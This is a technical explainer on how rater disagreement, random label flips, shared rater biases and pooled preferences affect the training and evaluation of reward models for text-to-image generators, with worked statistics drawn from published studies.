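Small average differences between groups of raters can still change the labels of particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary safety check, in which five people rate an image and their average rating determines whether it is labeled safe. They repeatedly drew five raters from one ethnic group and five from everyone else. Of the 450 images about bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black panels each tended to flag 24 to 28 (5 to 6%) that the other panel passed.

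These results probably overstate how much groups disagree about ordinary images, because the team chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed. Judging harm also depends more on a person's experience than counting apples does. Still, the results are a good reason to check who the raters are when prompts involve people, customs or places.

### Telling mistakes from genuine disagreement

The votes alone rarely show why people disagreed, but a developer can collect more information about a sample of the images.

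Asking the same person to rate images again can reveal rating errors. In the study with disability organisations, one representative rescored some of the images six months later. Agreement between the two sets of scores was 0.54 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Most of the changes were by a single point. In several published examples, the rater lowered a score after noticing something they had missed, such as a blindfold on a blind person or an implausible guide dog, so the earlier scores were label errors. But this was only one person, and *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* suggests that the rater had also become more critical over time.

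Repeated answers can be used to estimate how much disagreement slips can explain. Suppose raters who see the same pairs twice make the same choice 90% of the time, but two different raters agree on only 70%. If slips were the only problem, two raters would also agree about 90% of the time. Let d be the share of pairs on which two raters hold opposite views. They then agree on 90% of the pairs where their views match and 10% of those where they don't:

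0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × d = 0.7, so d = 0.25

In this example, two raters truly differ on a quarter of the pairs. But the method can't detect mistakes that a rater repeats. Someone who thinks Irn-Bru is a beer, for example, will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

Asking raters for reasons helps distinguish mistakes from differences in standards. Dutta and colleagues report three raters' comments on images for the prompt "a t-shirt with Carpe Diem written on it". One gave a 3 and wrote that the image aligned with the prompt. Another gave a 1 because the words were missing. The third gave a 2 because the image looked distorted. If they were all looking at the same image, one of the first two made a mistake, since anyone can check whether the words are there. The third rater applied a different standard, which is not a mistake.

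A developer can show a rater the disputed detail to learn whether a disagreement is genuine. If someone who answered "match" sees the note "another rater counted two apples" and changes their answer, the original was an error. If they reply that the sliver at the back is a third apple, the disagreement is genuine. Some raters will give in to be agreeable, so the note should be neutral and keeping the first answer should be easy.

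It also helps to look at what the contested images have in common. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images of human-like animals and other characters, raters mostly disagreed about ambiguous details, such as a choice of colour or a piece of clothing, and rarely about explicit ones, such as a noose. Kraus and Kroll recommend doing this kind of check in a small pilot and asking whether clearer instructions would settle each disagreement. If they would, the developer can revise the instructions before paying for the full set of ratings.

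Comparing groups can reveal differences that random slips wouldn't produce. For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. This ratio would be close to 1 if slips caused all the disagreement and every group were equally careful. It was 1.04 for women, 1.12 for Black raters and about 1.4 for Black raters aged 18 to 27. A ratio well above 1 is evidence that a group sees something differently, but one near 1 is less informative, because two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity can still want different things from a picture.

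### Estimating an error rate from agreement

Most datasets come with only an agreement figure and none of this extra information. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 image pairs from 40 prompts. Two raters preferred the same image 65.3% of the time, and two researchers did so 71.2% of the time. The reported margins are wide, at 5.6 percentage points for the raters and 11.1 for the researchers, so it isn't clear that the researchers were really more consistent.

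With a few assumptions, the agreement between raters gives an error rate. Suppose every pair has one right answer and each rater finds it with probability p. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.653

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.653 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.78

Each rater errs on about 22% of pairs. We reject the equation's other solution, 0.22, because it would mean that raters usually pick the worse image. Varying the agreement figure within its margin gives error rates from 18 to 28%. The same calculation gives an error rate of 17% for the researchers.

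A majority of three is wrong if at least two of the three raters are wrong. With ε = 1 − p, the probability is

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ ≈ 0.13

Using three raters per pair instead of one would cut the errors from 22% to 13%, and using five would cut them to about 8%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If raters tend to miss the same things, the majority is wrong more often than the formula predicts.

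It also assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is false. Suppose instead that raters are right 95% of the time on a third of the pairs and 60% of the time on the rest. Two raters would still agree about 65% of the time, but extra raters would help much less.

| | All pairs equally hard | One third easy, two thirds hard |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters agree | 65% | 65% |
| One rater is wrong | 22% | 28% |
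| The majority of three is wrong | 13% | 24% |
| The majority of five is wrong | 8% | 21% |

The 13% is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one. But most of the remaining errors are on pairs whose images are nearly equal, where a wrong label matters less.

The assumption of a single right answer is the most doubtful, because ImageReward's raters were ranking images by overall preference. If 78% of people prefer one image and 22% the other, two of them will also agree about 65% of the time, without anyone making a mistake. On the cat-girl pair, 25 people split 18 to 7. If one image were clearly right and each person had a 22% chance of error, the average split would be about 19.5 to 5.5, so the actual split fits rater error as well as it fits a real difference in taste.

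Other agreement figures for ImageReward provide a partial check on the 22% estimate. If a majority of three raters is right 87% of the time and a researcher 83% of the time, they should agree on about 74% of pairs, and Xu and colleagues report 73.4%. But they also report that individual raters agreed with the raters' majority only 53.9% of the time, and errors of the assumed kind can't produce a figure below 71%. The 22% is therefore best treated as a rough estimate of how often one rater departs from the usual answer, for whatever reason.

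### Combining several answers

Suppose three raters judge the two-apple picture, and two call it a match. The simplest rule is to use the majority answer and label the picture a match. This works well when there is a right answer and most people find it. But it treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one, and when one of the answers is rare, a large share of its labels can each depend on a single rater's vote.

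*AnimalFarm* shows how large that share can be. Two raters agreed on 96.0% of the images, and a third person settled the other 4.0%, calling 66.2% of those hateful. The alpha of 0.562 implies that only about 5% of the initial answers were "hateful", so roughly half of the images that ended up with a "hateful" label got it from the third person's vote. The same would happen with alignment labels if a generator rarely made mistakes and raters disagreed about many of them.

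With more raters, a developer can require a clearer margin. *TIT-Score* used 15 raters and allowed ties. Without a strong consensus, an image could still win if at least eight raters expressed a preference and at least 75% of those chose it. Pairs with a split such as 7–6–2 or 5–5–5 went to a final arbitration. The 75% rule keeps a preference that only some raters have, but it also lets an image win with the votes of fewer than half the raters, as when six choose it, two choose the other image and seven call a tie.

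Raters can also discuss a case before anyone assigns a label. One of the disability organisations held a workshop with 16 people and consulted more than 50 others over three months before a single representative scored the images on the community's behalf. Discussion can settle questions of policy, such as whether a badly drawn device matters more than a respectful setting. But it is slow, and the final scores don't show how many members of the community would have disagreed.

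When raters score on a scale, developers usually take the mean as the label. The mean takes into account the size of each score but doesn't show how spread out the scores were. The hedgehog picture's average of 2 as a phone background came from scores of 1, 2 and 3, but three scores of 2 would have given the same label. Strict and lenient raters also shift the mean, so it makes sense to first compare each rater's scores with that rater's own average, provided that everyone has rated a similar mix of images.

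#### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the vote share instead of choosing a winner. If 18 of 25 people prefer image A, the label is y = 0.72, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes

loss = −y × log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − y) × log σ(r_B − r_A)

With a soft label of 0.72 for A, the loss is smallest when A's score is log(0.72 / 0.28) ≈ 0.94 higher than B's. If the developer records only that A won, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training pushes the two scores further apart than the votes justify. Training on the 25 votes as separate comparisons has the same effect as using the soft label.

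Good evidence from a related task supports soft labels. In 2019, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected about 50 judgements of which object each small photograph showed. Models trained on the full spread of answers recognised objects in unfamiliar photographs better than models trained on single labels.

Image pairs rarely get many votes. With three votes, a soft label (the share of votes for one image) can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, and a label of 1 trains the reward model to make the gap between the two images' scores as large as possible. Adding one imaginary vote to each side turns a 3–0 result into 0.8, which is a more sensible target. Mistaken clicks also distort soft labels. If everyone prefers A but clicks on B by mistake 22% of the time, the label for A will be about 0.78. The reward model would still rank the images correctly, but it would underestimate how much better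 A is.

#### Weighting raters by reliability

Some raters are more careful than others, and a developer can estimate this without knowing the right answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for combining doctors' assessments of patients. It works as follows:

1. Start with the majority answer for each image.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these labels to estimate how often the rater is wrong. The method estimates this separately for each true answer, so it can recognise someone who nearly always says "match".
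3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

If there are two possible answers, equally likely in advance, and a rater is right with probability p whichever is true, the rater's vote has a weight of log(p / (1 − p)). A careful rater who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, and an average rater who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. If one careful rater says that the third apple is missing and two average raters say that the picture matches, the careful rater's vote outweighs the other two by 2.9 to 1.7. The probability that the apple is missing is then about 78%, but a simple majority would have labeled the picture a match.

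The method needs a fair number of answers from each rater and enough images judged by several people. It also assumes that there is one right answer and that raters err independently. When these assumptions fail, the method can make the labels worse. An Indian rater who expects a sacred fire at the wedding will look unreliable if most of the other raters don't know about it. If most raters don't bother to count, the one who does will get a low weight.

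Kraus and Kroll distinguish two kinds of task, which helps in choosing between these methods. If a task asks for something anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is an error to resolve. The spread of answers is part of the result when people must draw on their own experience and beliefs. Anyone can count the apples in an image, so a majority vote or a reliability model makes sense for that task. Judging whether an image shows "a peaceful kitchen" depends more on the rater, so it is better to keep the vote shares.

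### What discarding contested cases costs

Many developers drop the images or prompts on which raters disagree, as HPDv3 does with its confidence threshold. In the simple model above, each rater is wrong 22% of the time. Keeping only pairs on which three raters are unanimous lowers the error rate from 13% to about 2%, but it discards 52% of the pairs.

The results are worse with a mix of easy and hard pairs. In the example with one third easy pairs, the developer still loses about 53% of the data, but 9% of the remaining labels are wrong. Easy pairs also make up 60% of what remains, up from 33%. The reward model would train on fewer of the close decisions it most needs to learn.

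Wiles and colleagues' "reliable prompts" show both effects in real data. They kept a prompt only if, for each of the four generators and each of the three formats that rate single images, its disagreement was less than half the largest found on any prompt for that generator and format. They also removed prompts for which every answer on the scale was "unsure". This left 531 of about 1,000 prompts from existing collections and 725 of about 1,000 written to cover specific skills.

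They then checked agreement on side-by-side comparisons, which they had not used to select the prompts. On the existing prompts, discarding nearly half raised average alpha only from 0.45 to 0.47, and alpha fell for one pair of generators. On the prompts written by skill, alpha rose more, from about 0.55 to 0.62, with a smaller loss of prompts.

Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining prompts may be easier and that some of the removed prompts were meaningful. Since raters disagreed more about long prompts, a filter like this probably removes many of the detailed requests that are hardest for generators. Filtering can make sense for ranking generators, because results from the different formats conflicted less on the reliable prompts. But a reward model trained on the filtered set would see too few of the prompts on which users most need help.

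Developers can also select ratings by who gave them. To test ImageReward, Xu and colleagues chose 466 prompts from raters who agreed more with the researchers, and used the remaining prompts for training. This probably removed some careless answers from the test, where errors make every reward model look worse. But it also removed careful raters who disagreed with the researchers. ImageReward's 65.1% accuracy on this test therefore measures how well it predicts the ratings of people who share the researchers' view of a good image, and its accuracy for everyone else could be lower.

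Setting contested cases aside is usually better than deleting them. Kraus and Kroll mention keeping them as a separate training or test set. A developer can then report accuracy separately for clear and contested pairs, and return to the contested ones if the reward model handles long prompts badly. This requires storing every individual answer with an anonymous rater code, because the votes can't be recovered from a majority label.

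## What random label errors do to a learned reward

Some labels will be wrong even with careful raters and sensible rules for combining their answers. The simplest case to analyse is a fixed flip rate, where every comparison has the same probability ε of having its winner and loser swapped, whatever the images show.

### How flips shrink the score gap

Suppose image A's true score is higher than image B's by Δ, so raters choose A with probability σ(Δ). The dataset then records a win for A either because a rater chose A and nothing went wrong, or because a rater chose B and a slip reversed the answer. Adding the two probabilities gives

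P(recorded win for A) = (1 − ε) × σ(Δ) + ε × (1 − σ(Δ)) = (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same formula for language models. With a true reward gap of 2 and a flip rate of 20%, A's share of the recorded wins falls from 0.881 to 0.728. A reward model trained in the usual way doesn't correct for the flips, so it fits a gap of log(0.728 / 0.272) ≈ 0.99, about half the true gap.

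A still comes out ahead because, for any flip rate below one half, its recorded share is above 50% exactly when its true share is. At one half the labels contain no information, and above one half the order reverses.

The table shows the gap that a reward model would fit to a single pair with unlimited data.

| True gap | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
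| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 |
| Very large | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |

Large reward gaps shrink the most. With 20% of labels flipped, no gap implied by the labels can exceed 1.39, because even the worst image wins a fifth of its recorded comparisons. The implied gaps also no longer add up. If image A's true reward is 2 above B's and B's is 2 above C's, the labels for those two pairs together imply that A is nearly 2 above C, but the labels for A against C imply only 1.32. The learned reward has to be a compromise, because one score per image can't match all three gaps.

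Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so shrinkage alone does not change which output it selects. Shrinkage matters more in reinforcement learning, where the developer weighs the reward against the distance from the original generator. Halving every score gap has the same effect as doubling β, the weight on that distance, so the generator changes less than the developer intended.

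In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) deliberately flipped labels in four public datasets of preferences between chatbot answers, then trained reward models of several sizes. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, and Shen and colleagues conclude that the flips mostly made the models less certain rather than reversing their choices. On one dataset the probabilities became more accurate, because the models trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

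These percentages make the loss in accuracy look smaller than it is, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%.

### The cost in data

Flips also make it harder to find out which image is ahead. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A. A flip rate of 20% reduces A's recorded share to 53%, so its lead over an even split falls from 5 points to 3. The number of votes needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of that lead. For a 95% chance that the majority favours A, a developer needs about 270 votes without flips and about 750 with them. For any close pair, the number grows by a factor of roughly

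1 / (1 − 2ε)²

which is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Clear-cut pairs also need more votes, but never many. With a true gap of 2, three votes give the right majority 96% of the time, and with 20% flips it takes about eleven to do as well.

A reward model rarely sees hundreds of votes on one pair, but it can learn from many similar pairs, and theory gives the same factor there. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error of their method, a version of DPO corrected for flips, is at most proportional to

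(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d / n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping this limit constant as ε rises requires n to grow by 1/(1 − 2ε)². Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find the same dependence for ordinary DPO and related methods, again for language models and under simplifying assumptions about the data.

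The factor helps in deciding whether better raters are worth their price. Cutting the flip rate from 30% to 20% is worth as much as having 2.25 times the data, which would justify hiring raters who cost twice as much per answer. Cutting it from 20% to 10% is worth only 1.8 times the data, which would not justify doubling the cost. If one rater errs on 22% of pairs and a majority of three errs on 13%, each majority label is worth about 1.75 times as much as a single rating but costs three times as much. This supports starting with one rating on each of many pairs, as long as the errors are random and the developer has enough images.

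### Why some inconsistency helps

If raters always chose the better image, their choices would show only the order of the images, not how much better one is than another. Suppose there are three attempts at the apple prompt: A is excellent, B is slightly worse and C is a picture of a bicycle. The raters would always choose A over B and B over C, so nothing in the data would show that B is much closer to A than to C. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine the relative sizes of the two reward gaps either, since it keeps falling as both grow.

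Now suppose raters are inconsistent when two images are close. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, the reward gaps under the Bradley-Terry model are 0.2 and 2.9. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that, in general, choices that follow this model reveal the size of reward differences, whereas noiseless choices reveal only the order. It adds that many other kinds of noise do not reveal the size.

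Random flips are equally likely whether two images differ a little or a lot, so their frequency doesn't indicate the size of the difference. Suppose the prompt asks for an apple, and consistent raters compare a good apple picture (A), a slightly worse one (B), and a picture of a bicycle (C). If 20% of their answers are flipped at random, A beats B in 80% of the records, and B beats C in 80% too. A reward model trained on these records would learn that the drop from A to B is as large as the drop from B to C.

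If one image in a pair gets 80% of the votes, the split could come from flipped labels or from raters' real uncertainty about which image fits the prompt better. Attention checks can separate the two, for example by showing raters an apple and a bicycle for the prompt "an apple". If they choose the bicycle 5% of the time, the flip rate is about 5%, at least for easy pairs.

Developers can also ask raters directly about the size of a difference. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing a rater two comparisons and asking which preference is stronger. For example, a rater might prefer an image of three apples to one of a bicycle more strongly than to one of two apples. Training then makes the reward gap larger for the stronger preference. In the paper's tests on language models, this improved the generated answers, but the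 labels came from existing scores or another language model, so it is still unclear how reliably people can answer such questions.

### Errors that gather on certain pairs

A single flip rate for all pairs is unrealistic, because people make more mistakes when images are nearly equal. Im and Li also analyse this case. In their second model of errors, the recorded label favours A with probability

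σ(Δ / ω)

where a larger ω means less certain judgements. If ω is 2, a true gap of 2 becomes 1 and a gap of 4 becomes 2. All gaps shrink in proportion, there is no ceiling, and the fitted gaps still add up. For the same number of wrong labels, this does much less damage to the scores than uniform flips do.

A dataset can therefore contain a large share of "wrong" labels and still be useful. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels a perfectly consistent judge would give. The paper still found the same scaling trend as with perfect labels, with a slightly looser fit. It suggests that noisy labels may require more comparisons to show the trend clearly.

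The order of two images with similar rewards remains hard to learn. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains that a learned reward puts two items in the wrong order when its error is larger than the margin between them. An error of 0.3 in the gap doesn't change the order of two images whose rewards differ by 2, but it may reverse the order if they differ by only 0.2.

The effect of label errors also depends on how well the reward model can distinguish the items being compared. Im and Li trained language models to tell statements that express a given trait from statements that don't, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. For one trait, the models' internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, and accuracy didn't fall much until the flip rate was high. For another trait, the representations were closer together, and accuracy began to fall at a much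 lower flip rate. A smaller language model, which separated the statements less well, was also more sensitive to flips.

The same probably holds for images. Su and colleagues found that popular reward models did poorly on counting tests, so these models may barely distinguish a picture of two apples from a picture of three. If so, a rate of flipped labels that hardly affects what a reward model learns about style could prevent it from learning to count.

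The average flip rate can also be well below one half when most labels in one group are wrong. Suppose raters err on 10% of ordinary pairs but on 60% of pairs where the image with the wrong number of objects is prettier. If a fifth of all pairs are of this second kind, the overall error rate is only 20%, but more data would make the reward model more confident in the wrong order for that fifth. Im and Li expect their guarantee to apply to varying flip rates if one substitutes the average for ε. That seems reasonable when the errors are scattered, but not when they are concentrated in a type of image that the reward model can recognise.

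In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of training pairs with the weakest estimated preferences made the reward model noticeably worse on test data, and swapping the winner and loser in those pairs improved it. This suggests that most of those labels disagreed with the standard used in the test, because swapping turns a flip rate of ε into 1 − ε and so should help only if ε is above one half.

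### Memorising wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that the reward model learns the overall pattern in the votes. A large neural network can instead memorise individual labels. Most training pairs have a single label, and a flexible enough model can recognise each pair and score the image marked as better far above the other. Its training loss then approaches zero, but it has also learned every flipped label.

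Flipped labels have an outsized effect because the loss gives more weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the model's prediction. The size of a pair's gradient on the score gap is one minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner. If the model correctly scores image A 2 points higher, a correct label produces a gradient of size 0.12, while a flipped label produces one of size 0.88 in the opposite direction, more than seven times as large. When the model can only learn general patterns, these opposing gradients balance at a smaller score gap. If it can fit each pair separately, it can match every label, including the flipped ones.

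When Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward, the model converged quickly, then overfitted and got worse. They got the best results by freezing 70% of the layers in the initial network. *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, describes reward models whose performance collapsed when they were trained on the same data a second time. Its developers made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality examples, then trained on about 350,000 better ones with a much lower learning rate. Ban and colleagues also made one pass over their 5 million Arena votes, after removing careless voters and poor prompts. They randomly varied the images' brightness, contrast and saturation, which should make individual images harder to memorise.

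None of these reports isolates the effect of wrong labels, since a model can also overfit to correct ones. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured memorisation more directly in reward models for chatbots. They trained the same model separately on 25 random subsets of the data, with each pair missing from five of the subsets. They compared how confidently the models predicted a pair's label when they had trained on that pair and when they had not.

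The models memorised pairs with a large difference between the two answers' ratings the most, even though close and contested pairs are the hardest to predict from general rules. When the ratings were far apart, the models could lower their loss by pushing the two answers' scores even further apart.

Verhoeven and colleagues also found that the reward models learned to favour the style of particular chatbots and memorised many of the exceptions, where a usually weaker chatbot had won. Some of those wins must be label errors and others the result of good answers, and a model that memorises both has not learned to tell them apart. An image reward model could likewise learn to favour the look of particular generators and memorise the exceptions.

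More data doesn't always help when label errors combine with misleading features. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied rewards for agents that learn by acting, using simulated raters. When the labels contained errors, adding more comparisons appeared to make the results worse. Errors also did more damage when the data contained distracting features unrelated to the true reward. By one measure, rewards trained with errors were closer to the true reward than properly trained ones on data like the training data, but further from it in the situations the agents later reached. Image generators are a different setting, but a developer who tests a reward only on images like those in its training set could miss the same problem.

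### Pooling raters who want different things

Combining the answers of people with different wishes can distort a reward even if nobody makes a mistake. Let image A be the pretty picture with two apples and image B the plain one with three. Suppose 70% of raters mildly prefer A, with a gap of 1, while 30% are making a counting book and strongly prefer B, with a gap of 5. The chance that a randomly chosen rater picks A is

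0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−5) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.007 ≈ 0.51

so the reward model puts A very slightly ahead. But the average preference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, clearly in favour of B. Strong feelings count for little because each choice is only one vote. Raising a person's gap from 1 to 5 raises the chance of the corresponding vote from 73% to 99%, and it can't go much higher.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects raters' answers but is not an input to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority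 but greatly harms the students who need it.

With enough data and all pairs compared equally often, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss provably ranks items by their average chance of beating the others, which is the ranking given by the Borda count voting rule. Flipping each label with probability ε changes each average from x to (1 − 2ε)x + ε. This preserves the ranking when ε is below 1/2, even though the log-odds of the comparisons no longer add up across pairs as the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

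The Borda count can contradict a clear majority. In a hypothetical example, a third picture, C, is a slightly less attractive version of the two-apple picture. 60% of raters care most about the number and rank the pictures B, A, C, while 40% care most about looks and rank them A, C, B.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pretty, two apples) | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
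| B (plain, three apples) | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C (less pretty, two apples) | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer the picture with three apples to either of the others, but the reward model gives the highest score to the pretty picture with two. If C were not in the dataset, B would get the highest score. The ranking of two images can therefore depend on which other images the developer happened to include.

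Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling raters' comparisons gives a ranking that matches the average preference if the raters' differences act like the same random noise on every image. The ranking can differ from the average preference when some images matter far more to one group than to another. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average preference from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a strong preference and a mild one can produce the same choice.

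Numerical ratings carry some information about the strength of a rater's judgment, and fitting a reward to them by least squares trains it to predict the average rating. But people use scales differently, and a small group can gain influence over the average by giving extreme scores. Whether the average is the right target depends on what the developer wants the generator to do.

Mixing answers to different questions creates hidden context too. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a chatbot dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, the one trained only on helpfulness 52%, and the one trained on both 25%. A developer who pools votes on "which image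 matches the prompt?" with votes on "which image do you like?" should expect the learned reward to blend the two similarly.

To detect such cases, they trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but 53% for the two combined. This drop makes the mixture detectable even when no one recorded which question each rater answered. Images with an unusually wide range of predicted scores would be worth checking.

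### How test errors hide progress

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of test pairs on which it picks the recorded winner. If the model is truly right with probability a, and the test labels have independent errors at rate ε, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε = (1 − 2ε)a + ε

If 20% of the test labels are randomly flipped, a perfect reward model scores 80%, one that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 68%. A 10-point improvement in true accuracy therefore appears as 6 points. A larger test set makes these scores more precise but doesn't raise them, and detecting a given improvement between two models takes about 2.8 times as many pairs as it would with error-free labels.

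ImageReward's accuracy on its own test set is 65.1%, which sounds poor when guessing gives 50%. The previous section's rough estimate was that one rater errs on about 22% of ImageReward pairs. If that holds for the test labels, a perfect reward model would score only 78%, and ImageReward's true accuracy would be

(0.651 − 0.22) / (1 − 2 × 0.22) ≈ 0.77

Label error rates from 18 to 28% imply true accuracies from 74 to 84% for the reward model. As a rough check, a reward model that is right 77% of the time should agree with a majority vote that is right 87% of the time on about 70% of pairs. Xu and colleagues report 70.5%, although with a margin of nearly 19 points.

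The estimate may still be too generous. Xu and colleagues chose test raters who agreed with the researchers, so the test labels may contain fewer errors than 22%. If ImageReward has learned mistakes that its raters share, the test also scores those mistakes as correct. Some of the 22% is genuine disagreement, which a better model can't resolve.

Later models score only slightly higher on the same test. Su and colleagues report 65.7% for HPSv2 and 66.8% for HPSv3. On tests of matching an image to the right caption, ImageReward averaged 68.5%, HPSv2 66.3% and HPSv3 76.5%. Label errors can explain only part of why the models differ so much less on the preference test. Correcting for a 22% error rate widens HPSv3's lead over ImageReward on that test from 1.7 points to about 3, still far less than its 8-point lead on the caption tests. The preference test evidently depends little on whether a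 model can interpret an image correctly.

*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (Gambashidze, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.4% accuracy on the ImageReward test for a model that reasons in words before choosing an image. The paper's main innovation, rewarding explanations that also led a second model to the same choice, added only 0.2 points on this test. It raised accuracy from 72% to 76% on 5,139 pairs of images from newer generators, each with at least 20 votes and strong agreement. Labels based on so many votes contain few random errors, so real improvements are easier to see. But a 22% label error rate would shrink a 4-point gain to about 2 points, not 0.2, so the difference in images must matter as well.

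Most of these models match or exceed 65.3%, which Gambashidze and colleagues list as the score of a single human. That figure is the rate at which two of Xu and colleagues' raters agreed, and *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) explains that errors by either rater lower it. If each rater is right 78% of the time, a reward model needs to be right only slightly more often than one rater to beat 65.3%.

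In a similar comparison, Pick-a-Pic reported that its reward model, PickScore, predicted users' choices about 70% of the time, compared with 68% for human experts. This doesn't mean PickScore judges images better than people do, because the experts had to guess what a stranger had chosen, including any slips and personal tastes, while PickScore had learned from hundreds of thousands of such choices.

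Dividing each item's raters into two groups gives a safer estimate of the highest possible score. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) does this for texts that people labelled with emotions. It calculates this ceiling from one group's answers and tests the model on the other's, so that chance patterns in one set of answers can't affect both. It treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a sign that the estimate is too low or that test labels leaked into training, not as superhuman performance. The method needs several raters per item, so it wouldn't work for Pick-a-Pic's single votes.

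## Biases that raters share and reward models learn

Random label errors shrink the gaps between scores, but the better image normally still scores higher. A bias that most raters share can reverse that order, and the usual checks on ratings won't detect it.

Suppose raters pick the image that better matches the apple prompt, and 95% pick the pretty picture with two apples over the plain one with three. If raters split this way on every comparison in the dataset, alpha is (2 × 0.05 − 1)² = 0.81, which meets the usual standard for reliable data. Alpha would also be 0.81 if 95% of raters had chosen correctly, because reversing every answer leaves agreement unchanged.

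Extra ratings only give the reward model stronger evidence for the wrong order. Suppose the bias is milder and 70% of raters choose the pretty picture, which gives it a Bradley-Terry lead of 0.85. The 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about 0.42 to 1.27 with 100 votes, and from 0.80 to 0.89 with 10,000.

The reward model also learns how much weight to give each quality. Suppose that when two apple pictures are equally pretty, the one with the right number gets 65% of the votes, a lead of 0.62. If the effects simply add up, the pretty light adds 0.62 + 0.85 = 1.47, more than twice as much as the third apple. The reward model may then apply the same relative weights to prompts about dogs and chairs.

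### What sways raters

The best direct evidence that attractiveness sways raters comes from a study of faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank sets of four faces. They told the participants that AI had generated all the faces, but half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the images by "fidelity/quality" and others by aesthetic preference. Afterwards, everyone scored each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

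The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, which should have had similar fidelity. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether they were ranking by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). Asking about fidelity instead of preference reduced this bias (p = 0.028) but did not remove it. Part of the association may have arisen because participants who had just ranked a face highly then called it more attractive.

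Mannering and colleagues also used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, a chess system that converts wins and losses into points. They matched less attractive real faces against more attractive generated ones, with average attractiveness scores of 34 and 68. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, which corresponds to winning roughly two comparisons in three. When the real faces were more attractive, by a smaller margin of 64 to 54, they led by only 12 points. Because the match-ups were chosen deliberately, they show that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard but don't measure how much it has distorted any existing one.

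None of these participants judged alignment. A handsome face could plausibly make raters overlook a missing hat. One of Gecko's raters apparently took a point off a correct image of a giraffe because it was black and white, but that is a single case.

The obvious control is to ask about beauty and alignment separately, so that raters can credit an image's beauty without raising its alignment score. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson's *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2026) provides some indirect support. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators, judging each pair overall and on six separate attributes. Their overall ratings correlated strongly with aesthetics, style, artifacts, anatomy and composition, but not with whether the image contained the requested objects. If liking an image had led these raters to credit it with the right objects, the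 overall and object ratings should have correlated too.

The same result is a problem for anyone who trains an alignment reward on overall preferences, since those preferences apparently contain little information about objects. The choice of images may partly explain the result, though. If both images in most pairs contained the right objects, object accuracy had little chance to affect the overall rating.

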